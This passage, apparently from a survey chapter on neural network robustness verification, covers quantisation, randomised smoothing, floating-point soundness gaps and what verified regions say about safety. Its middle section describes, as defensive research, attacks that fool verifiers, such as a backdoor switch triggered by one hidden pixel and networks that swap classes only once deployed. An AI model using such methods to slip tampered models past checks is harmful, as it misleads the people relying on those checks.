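Sena and colleagues show this with the network from the start of this section. They require its output to be at least 2.7 for the input (0.749, 0.498). In exact arithmetic the output is 2.745, which meets the requirement. They then allow only six binary digits after the point, so every value is a multiple of 1/64. If the device drops the remaining digits, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64 and the output falls to 2.6875 (the paper gives 2.6867), which breaks the requirement. If it rounds to the nearest multiple instead, the inputs become 0.75 and 0.5 and the output is 2.75, which meets it.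 A verifier must therefore model both how many digits the device keeps and whether it drops or rounds the rest.

Bit-vector solvers can represent such details exactly. They treat each number as a fixed-length row of bits and each addition or multiplication as an operation on those bits, including any loss of digits. For a binarised network, in which weights and activations have only two possible values, the whole problem reduces to true-or-false logic.

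Sena and colleagues cite a proof that quantisation makes verification computationally harder, even though it leaves only finitely many possible values. The example shows part of the reason. In real arithmetic, a ReLU network becomes a weighted sum once each unit is fixed as on or off, but in fixed-point arithmetic the problem is still not linear, because dropping digits adds a small jump at every multiple of 1/64.

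Their own tool translates the network into program code and runs program-checking software on it. Before the solver starts, the tool calculates limits for each variable to narrow the search. It also replaces smooth activation functions with lookup tables. They report that the tool verified the network or found an adversarial example in 52 test cases, and that runs took under an hour for networks with hundreds of units. These networks are far smaller than the ones α,β-CROWN can handle.

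Results were similar on the competition's larger traffic-sign networks, whose convolutional layers are binarised. No tool proved any of the 45 cases safe. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 and left nine unsettled. These counterexamples suggest that many of the regions were unsafe to begin with, so the lack of proofs doesn't by itself show how hard binarised networks are to verify.

Exhaustive search runs the quantised network as it is, so dropped digits need no special treatment. Each run may also be faster, but the search still has to check every picture.

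### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks too large for any of these methods, but it changes the classifier first. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input dimension of each copy, runs the original network on the noisy copies, and returns the most common label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of the picture gets the label "cat", and suppose p is above ½. The new classifier then labels every input within an L2 distance of

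σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

as "cat", where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies. The formula comes from the worst possible network, one whose boundary between "cat" and everything else is flat. If that boundary lies at a distance t from the picture, the noise stays on the "cat" side with probability Φ(t/σ), so t is σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Moving the picture straight towards the boundary reduces the probability to ½ only when the picture arrives there. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other network with the same p can lose its majority sooner.

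Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies are labelled "cat", p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the certified radius is then 0.95. A million copies would raise it only to 1.09.

That L2 radius covers an L∞ ball of about four grey levels for a CIFAR-10 photograph, but less than one level for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the picture harder to recognise, which tends to lower p.

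In their 2018 survey, Huang and colleagues distinguish such statistical guarantees from those backed by a mathematical proof. The formula for the radius is a theorem, but p is an estimate. At 99.9% confidence, about one certificate in a thousand may rest on a value of p that is too high. Sampling a region directly can only put an upper limit on the share of its pictures that fail. Smoothing gives a guarantee for every input within the radius because it chooses each input's label by the share of noisy copies that receive it.

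The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network, used without the noise and the vote, may still mislabel a picture well within the certified radius. The smoothed classifier also has to run the network many times to label each picture. In practice it estimates the winning label from a limited number of noisy copies, so it has a small chance of returning a different label from the one in the certificate.

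## Does the result hold for the program that runs?

Most verifiers treat a network as a mathematical function of real numbers. The program that labels pictures only approximates that function. It usually works in floating point, a number format with a fixed number of digits, and rounds after almost every addition and multiplication. The program can therefore give a picture a different label from the one in the proof.

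### Three numbers, two answers

The 32-bit format that neural networks usually use keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. The exact sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 is 1. If a program first adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result needs 25 binary digits, so it rounds back to 16,777,216 and the total is 0. If the program adds the two large numbers first, the total is 1.

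A unit in a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and different machines add them in different orders. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small processors and then combines the partial sums. How it does this depends on the processor's model and the software library. Some libraries also rearrange the calculation. The Winograd method, for example, runs a convolutional layer faster but with larger rounding errors.

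Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways of running the same network in PyTorch, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. The outputs usually differed after one layer. They also changed a single input value by up to a millionth and found that the scores changed irregularly. No ReLU unit had switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have changed in proportion to the change in the input.

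Such small errors affect the label only when the top two scores are almost tied. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about a millionth apart. If "cat" has an exact score of 10.0000001 and "dog" has 10, either may come out ahead, depending on the machine.

### Proofs that failed on the running program

Jia and Rinard used such near-ties to disprove claims made by MIPVerify, a complete verifier built on a mixed-integer solver. They trained a small robust network for MNIST and another for CIFAR-10. For each test picture, they lowered the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove the region safe, and used the verifier to find the picture in that region with the smallest margin. They then made random changes of about 0.0000002 to that picture's values until the running program gave a wrong label.

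They tried 32 pictures from each dataset on all five implementations and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases on the Winograd implementation, and in between 8 and 18 on each of the other four.

The final changes are about 20,000 times smaller than one grey level, so an 8-bit image file can't store them. These cases show that the verifier is unsound, but not that a classifier that reads only such files would mislabel any picture it could receive.

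Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, found a failure that does affect image files. They assumed that an attacker designs the network and submits it for verification. They took an MNIST network that others had verified and added a hidden switch that depends on the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST picture. When that pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4.

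The switch contains a sum like the one above. The running network adds the numbers in an order that gives the right total, but the solver inside MIPVerify loses the small number and treats the switch as always off. For an L∞ radius of 0.1, MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test pictures had adversarial examples, the same as for the original network. The true figure was 100%, because brightening one pixel can change the network's answer for any picture.

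That attack exploits rounding error in the verifier, so a verifier that tracks its own rounding would avoid it. Szász and colleagues therefore exploited the difference between the exact network and its deployed version. Their networks work properly on some machines and swap the classes on another. The swap occurs only in the deployed version, so it misleads even verifiers whose bounds are sound for the exact network.

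### How much does rounding matter for ordinary networks?

Two of these attacks work only on a network that someone built to deceive. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested networks with and without such tampering, using Tobler and colleagues' formally verified certifier. That certifier calculates its Lipschitz constants in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own.

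On ordinary networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Murray found inputs for which the certificates were false, but only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Murray then searched for 8-bit pictures that contradicted a certificate at the radii Tobler and colleagues had used to evaluate the networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found none. The search was a gradient attack, so such pictures could still exist, but rounding errors in these networks are very small and most pictures pass the certifier's check by a comfortable margin.

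Murray next altered the networks by adding large numbers that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of the certified digits, the search found an 8-bit picture within that radius that the running program labelled differently. It did the same for 204 certified pictures on Fashion-MNIST and for 370 on CIFAR-10, which was 7.9% of the pictures certified on CIFAR-10.

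For an ordinary network that reads image files, rounding is a much smaller worry than a badly chosen region or a grid that is too coarse. Rounding is a more serious concern for someone verifying a network supplied by a stranger.

### Repairs

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary is not guaranteed to cover rounding errors, because the size of the errors depends on the network and an attacker can enlarge them. Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. This left the accuracy of their MNIST network unchanged and disabled the hidden switch for good about half the time. When the switch still worked, MIPVerify now found adversarial examples for 98.3% of the test pictures. They offer this only as a defence against their own attack and expect other attacks to appear.

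Murray's repair is more general. It calculates how far rounding could move the scores and demands a larger margin. Let m be the margin that the running program gives the original picture, L an upper limit on how fast the exact margin can change, and ε the radius. The usual check is m > Lε. Murray's is

m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin of the original picture and E₂ limits it for every picture in the region. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz constant describes only the exact network. We first pass from the program's margin to the exact one, at a cost of up to E₁. Moving to another picture in the region costs up to Lε, and returning to the program's margin there costs up to E₂.

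The two limits come from a standard result about sums. If a unit adds n products, the rounding error is at most

(1 + u)ⁿ − 1

times the total size of the products, ignoring their signs, plus a tiny allowance for numbers near zero. The constant u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers, and the result holds for any order of addition. For a sum of 784 products the factor is about 0.005%. In the 16-bit format, where u is 2⁻¹¹, it is 47%, and Murray found that the accumulated limits became too large for certification.

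With 32-bit numbers, the new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted, and took milliseconds per picture. It lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where Murray recovered most of the loss by measuring how much the 32-bit network's results differed from those of a 64-bit run. But the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, not the convolutional ones common in image classification. Murray proved the theory with a proof-checking program, but the certifier itself is Python code without such a proof.

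One can also verify the program's source code instead of the mathematical network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried eight general-purpose code verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of them and a wrong answer for 3%.

The failures can be very small. In one of Manino and colleagues' examples, the activation function x/(|x| + 1) should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for 15.000003. To score the tools, they needed to know the right answers in advance. They found those for the activation functions by brute force, which was feasible because a function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

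Designers can also remove the rounding errors from the network. Jia and Rinard propose making every activation a multiple of some step s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the rounding error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple gives the exact answer on any machine.

### Does checking every picture avoid the problem?

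Because an exhaustive search runs the classifier itself, Jia and Rinard claim in their later paper on rounded inputs that it is immune to floating-point error. They attach a condition, which is that the search must use the implementation that will be deployed or an accurate simulation of it. (Their own timings for the collision-avoidance networks come from PyTorch on a workstation, so the search would have to be repeated on the aircraft's computer.)

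Searching all 199,920 ways to change one pixel of a digit on the running program would find the hidden switch in the MNIST network, because 243 of the 255 changes to the top left pixel turn it on. If the search instead used a copy of the network on a machine that adds in the same order as the solver, the switch would stay off and the search would find nothing wrong with that pixel.

The table lists what has to match for the results of a search to carry over to a deployed image classifier that runs on a graphics processor.

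| What must match | Why it matters | Is it usually the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | processors split long sums differently | on a fixed device, yes; an online service may use several models |
| Library and settings | a new version may use another method for the same layer | only until the next update |
| Batch size, the number of pictures processed together | the library may choose its method by batch size | often not, since searches use large batches for speed |
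| Preprocessing | programs decode and resize pictures with different rounding | only if the search starts from the image file |
| Repeatable execution | some operations add partial sums in whatever order they finish | not by default, though libraries offer repeatable versions of many operations |

A camera or a vehicle with fixed software could meet all of these conditions. An online service that spreads its work over many machines and adjusts the batch size to demand probably can't.

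Matching the deployed program's batch size can make the search much slower. The search times given earlier assumed a million pictures a second, which in practice requires large batches. If the deployed program takes one picture at a time and needs a millisecond for each, checking every two-pixel change to an MNIST digit takes 231 days instead of 5.5 hours.

If execution isn't repeatable, the classifier could give the same file a different label on a later run. Zombori and colleagues point out that a parallel sum can be computed in exponentially many orders, so repeating each run a few times doesn't cover them all.

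Recording the margins can avoid most of these difficulties. Suppose we can prove that rounding never moves a score by more than e from its exact value on any machine we care about. Two machines then differ by at most 2e in each score and by at most 4e in the gap between two scores. If the search records every margin and the smallest is above 4e, all the labels hold on all those machines, in any order of addition and for any batch size. Otherwise, only pictures with margins of 4e or less need another run on the deployed program. The preprocessing still has to match. Finding e also requires the kind of analysis that Murray carried out, so the search then depends on a model of the arithmetic.

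A search that uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the points between grid inputs needs the same analysis even if it runs on the deployed machine. Murray notes that the floating-point version of a network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. The margin at each grid input must therefore cover rounding as well as the change in the exact scores. In the earlier example, where nine runs covered 81 two-pixel pictures, that leaves 0.11 of the smallest margin for rounding at the grid input and at the picture it covers. That is probably far more than an ordinary 32-bit network needs, but we can't prove that from the nine runs.

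## What does a verified region say about the safety of a system?

Suppose a verifier covers every picture in a region, varies every pixel (DLV left most of a layer untouched), and allows for rounding on the machine that will run the classifier. We then know that the program gives every picture in that region the same label, but not whether the label is right or whether the camera will ever produce such a picture.

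Goodfellow and Papernot point out two limits of such proofs. Nobody can list all the pictures around which a classifier should keep its label, because nobody can imagine every picture that will occur. The regions are also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers use small norm balls because people agree that everything in a small enough ball has the same label, but the full set of pictures that share a label is presumably larger and less regular in shape.

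### Do all the pictures in a region share a true label?

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to MNIST digits that make people see a different digit. Their program takes a digit, such as an 8, and finds the closest training picture of any other digit, after small shifts and rotations. It then moves the 8 towards that picture as far as the norm allows. For L0, it groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of the clusters. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

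Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Permitted change | Made by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average when it worked | program | 55% |
| L∞, 0.3 (76 grey levels) | program | 21% |
| L∞, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 (102 grey levels) | program | 37% |
| L∞, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

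They then tested the pictures on a network with a proof that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, it would give the digit's correct label to every picture within an L∞ distance of 0.4. The proof is correct, and the network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 pictures the program made at that radius. But its labels matched the people's labels on only 63% of those pictures and 12% of the ones made by hand.

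A proof can succeed on such a region if the classifier rounds every pixel value to black or white. When the original image is purely black and white, no change of up to 0.4 crosses the rounding threshold, so a single run verifies the whole ball, including the images in which people see another digit.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a counterpart of the ordinary adversarial example, in which a picture changes enough that people would label it differently but the classifier keeps its original label. Training against one failure can worsen the other. An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of the pictures they relabelled at a radius of 0.4, while a network that had withstood attacks at that radius for 60% of test digits agreed on 8%. These percentages come from a few dozen pictures, but all the robust networks that Tramèr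 and colleagues tested did worse than the ordinary one.

A radius of 102 levels is far larger than the one to eight levels in recent verification results on photographs, but the assumption can fail at these smaller radii too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ radius of eight levels. The network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test pictures. Three people and GPT-4 labelled those 2,629, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same label as the network.

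Those 727 pictures lie within eight levels of a test picture whichever network we verify. A network that was provably robust at all 10,000 test pictures would therefore have to give each of them a label that no longer fits. (The evidence is thin, because the three people all belonged to the research team and some of the originals were hard to label as well. On the other hand, nobody checked the regions where the attack failed, which may contain more such pictures.)

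Earlier researchers could easily have missed these changes because of how they searched. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that people's judgements stay stable under small changes generated with ordinary networks, but that networks trained to be robust reliably generate equally small changes that strongly alter what people see.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) suggests that every way of labelling images is sensitive to small changes to some extent. It proves that, for any classifier of n × n images, a change whose L2 size grows like √n can alter the label of nearly every image in all classes but one. For 224 × 224 grey images with values from 0 to 1, the size of this change is some constant multiple of about 15, while the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is 224. If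 people's judgements assign a label to every possible image, the theorem applies to them too. But almost all possible images look like random noise, so a result about nearly every image may not hold for photographs.

### Would a different region be better?

Shrinking the ball removes pictures whose true label has changed, but it also removes harmless ones. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip. The photograph still shows a rose hip after they add noise, motion blur or stronger colours, each at an L∞ distance of 240 levels. Another change of the same size turns it into a picture of a different class, so no L∞ radius includes the first three pictures and excludes the fourth.

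The alternative from Muthukumar and colleagues measures both the size and the direction of a change. For each picture, they find directions that lead towards training pictures with other labels, and count only how far a change moves in those directions. Suppose the only such training picture for our two grey pixels, (100, 150), is (140, 150). Brightening the first pixel then counts as a threat, but changing the second doesn't. With finitely many training pictures, linear inequalities define the resulting region, so a constraint solver could accept it, but Muthukumar and colleagues used it to run attacks. An exhaustive search would gain nothing from it, because the region allows large changes in most directions.

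The region also depends on which pictures are in the training set. A perfect distance measure would always place pictures with the same true label closer together than pictures with different ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since we could use it to label any new picture by its nearest labelled neighbour. If we could define exactly the right regions, we could therefore classify pictures without the network.

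Until then, a proof for one kind of region gives little assurance about changes of another kind. An L∞ proof for changes of up to eight grey levels doesn't cover a picture in which one pixel has changed by nine. According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), an L2 certificate of radius r for n input dimensions guarantees an L∞ radius of only r/√n. The L2 radius of 0.141 used in the CIFAR-10 results above therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of 0.65 of a grey level, which is smaller than any possible change to an 8-bit picture.

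Many changes that matter on a road fall outside all the usual balls:

- **Stickers.** A sticker that covers 20 × 20 pixels of a 224 × 224 colour photograph can change 1,200 values by any amount. There are about 10^2,890 possible stickers for each position, so enumeration is hopeless. A bound-based verifier could try to prove each of the 42,025 positions separately, with all 1,200 values free. Even then, the proof would cover an edit to the image and not the shadow the sticker casts or the glare on it.
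- **Weather and blur.** Fog changes nearly every pixel by a large amount and usually leaves the true label alone. A tool like VeriVis can check such a change completely if one or two numbers describe it. Snow has a position for every flake.
- **New objects.** A classifier with 43 kinds of traffic sign has to give one of those 43 labels to an advertisement. A verifier can prove that the label stays constant around the advertisement, although no available label is right.

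### From test pictures to new ones

A verified region around one photograph rarely contains the next photograph. If the camera moves slightly, pixels along the edge of an object change by far more than two levels, so we would have to verify the new photograph separately.

A set of test pictures does support a statistical statement. For example, α,β-CROWN proved that one of the CIFAR-10 networks was correct and robust to changes of two levels for 66.04% of 10,000 test pictures. If the pictures are independent draws from the same source as future ones, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the test share and the true share. With probability 1 − δ, the test share exceeds the true share by at most

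√(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

for N pictures. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is 1.2 percentage points. We can therefore be 95% confident that at least 64.8% of new pictures would pass the same check, but we don't know which ones.

This requires that nobody used the test pictures to train or choose the network. Vidot and colleagues describe bounds that start from the training pictures instead. These bounds have to allow for the model's complexity, because the network has adapted to those pictures. Goodfellow and Papernot note that such guarantees are often too conservative for engineers to use.

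Safety arguments also need much smaller failure rates than one in three. To be 95% confident that fewer than one picture in a million fails the check, we would have to verify about three million independent pictures without a failure. At a minute each, that takes 5.7 years of computing. Independent pictures are hard to get from video, because a thousand frames of one street are closer to one observation than to a thousand. This estimate would also no longer apply if the system were used in a country with different road signs.

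Published robustness figures often come from attacks, which give only an upper limit on the share of robust images, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes. The share that a sound verifier proves robust is a lower limit, which is more useful for a safety argument.

### Stable and wrong

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can certify each new picture as it arrives, but the system doesn't have the picture's true label, and the certificate doesn't provide it.

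Pointwise robustness compares the network's label for an altered picture with its label for the original. *Robust accuracy*, the figure in most test results, compares the network's label for the altered picture with the original's true label. Ideally, we would compare it with the altered picture's own true label. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines all three versions and notes that the last is inconvenient because that true label is usually unavailable. The table shows how the three versions can give different results for a picture of a 3.

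| Altered picture really shows | Network's labels, before and after | Same label as before? | Original's true label? | Altered picture's true label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 8, 8 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 3, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | 3, 5 | no | no | yes |

In the second row, the network misclassifies the original but is still pointwise robust. In the last row, the network is right both times, but a verifier would report its correct answer as an adversarial example.

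The second row matters most for security. Suppose someone has altered a picture of a stop sign so that the network classifies it as a speed limit sign. A verifier that starts from the altered picture may find that the network classifies every nearby picture the same way, and correctly return "safe". Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether an attacker has already altered the picture. They add that publishing the radius helps attackers, who can avoid searching within it.

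They also accept the reply that an incomplete guarantee is still an improvement, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. This objection is about how people present certificates, and a developer can address it by stating the region and the norm beside every result.

### What a verified region is good for

None of this affects the method's ability to find failures. A person can look at each counterexample to rule out the case in the last row of the table.

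A finite check is also a good regression test, meaning a test that developers repeat after every change to a program. Checking every one-pixel change to 10,000 MNIST digits takes about two billion runs, or 33 minutes at a million runs a second. If a label changes after an update, the developers know which picture to examine. A random attack gives a less clear comparison, because a failure it finds after the update may be one it missed before. Goodfellow and Papernot expected similar testing to be useful if full verification proved too hard. They gave the example of fuzzing, which had helped computer security and in which programmers run software on large numbers of generated inputs.

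A verified region is most useful when it covers a fault with a known and limited form. For example, a camera pixel can fail so that it always reads black or always reads white. The way the hardware fails defines the region, and the true label clearly stays the same. If each camera pixel supplies one pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph, there are 100,352 possible pictures with one such fault. VGG-19 processed about 134 pictures a second in the VeriVis experiments, so checking them all would take about 12 minutes per photograph. Checking every picture with two faulty pixels would take more than a year per photograph.

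Verifying a region is one step in arguing that a system is safe. Dreossi and colleagues describe any verification problem in terms of a system, the environment it works in, and a specification of correct behaviour. In a pointwise proof, the system is a network, the environment is whatever can alter one picture within the region, and the specification is that the label stays the same. For a car, the system includes the brakes, the environment is the road, and the specification might be that the car stops before the line. A proof about the network doesn't show that the car will meet this specification. The car may fail to stop even if the network reads a sign correctly in every frame, and it may still stop in time if the network misreads the sign in one frame and reads it correctly in the next ten.

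Vidot and colleagues summarise aviation rules as requiring a system to perform its intended function safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. Engineers can't write down every way a runway may look, so they describe the conditions in which the system is meant to work, collect pictures to represent them, and then have to show that the pictures represent them well enough. Robustness to altered pictures supports only part of the safety case, mainly how the system behaves with noise or a faulty sensor. The rest requires explanations of the network's decisions, control of the data, and limits on the network's error with new pictures.

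### What regulators ask for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, they include technical robustness, explainability and the reduction of safety risks. The assurance required would depend on how much authority the AI has and how much its failure would affect safety. On that basis, a classifier that suggests a runway to a pilot should need less evidence than one that steers the aircraft towards it.

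EASA plans a second proposal to connect these general rules to existing aviation regulations. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use to meet the objectives attached to EASA's design concepts. A developer who submits a set of verified regions therefore has to justify the choice of pictures, norm and radius, and argue for how much the result should count.

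Rules for road vehicles are at a similar stage. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2026) records French comments from June on a draft about AI under discussion at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle regulations. France wanted to keep deliberate manipulation of inputs on the draft's list of risks, and commented on the wording of measures against a lack of robustness. The comments don't specify a region, a radius or a method of proof.
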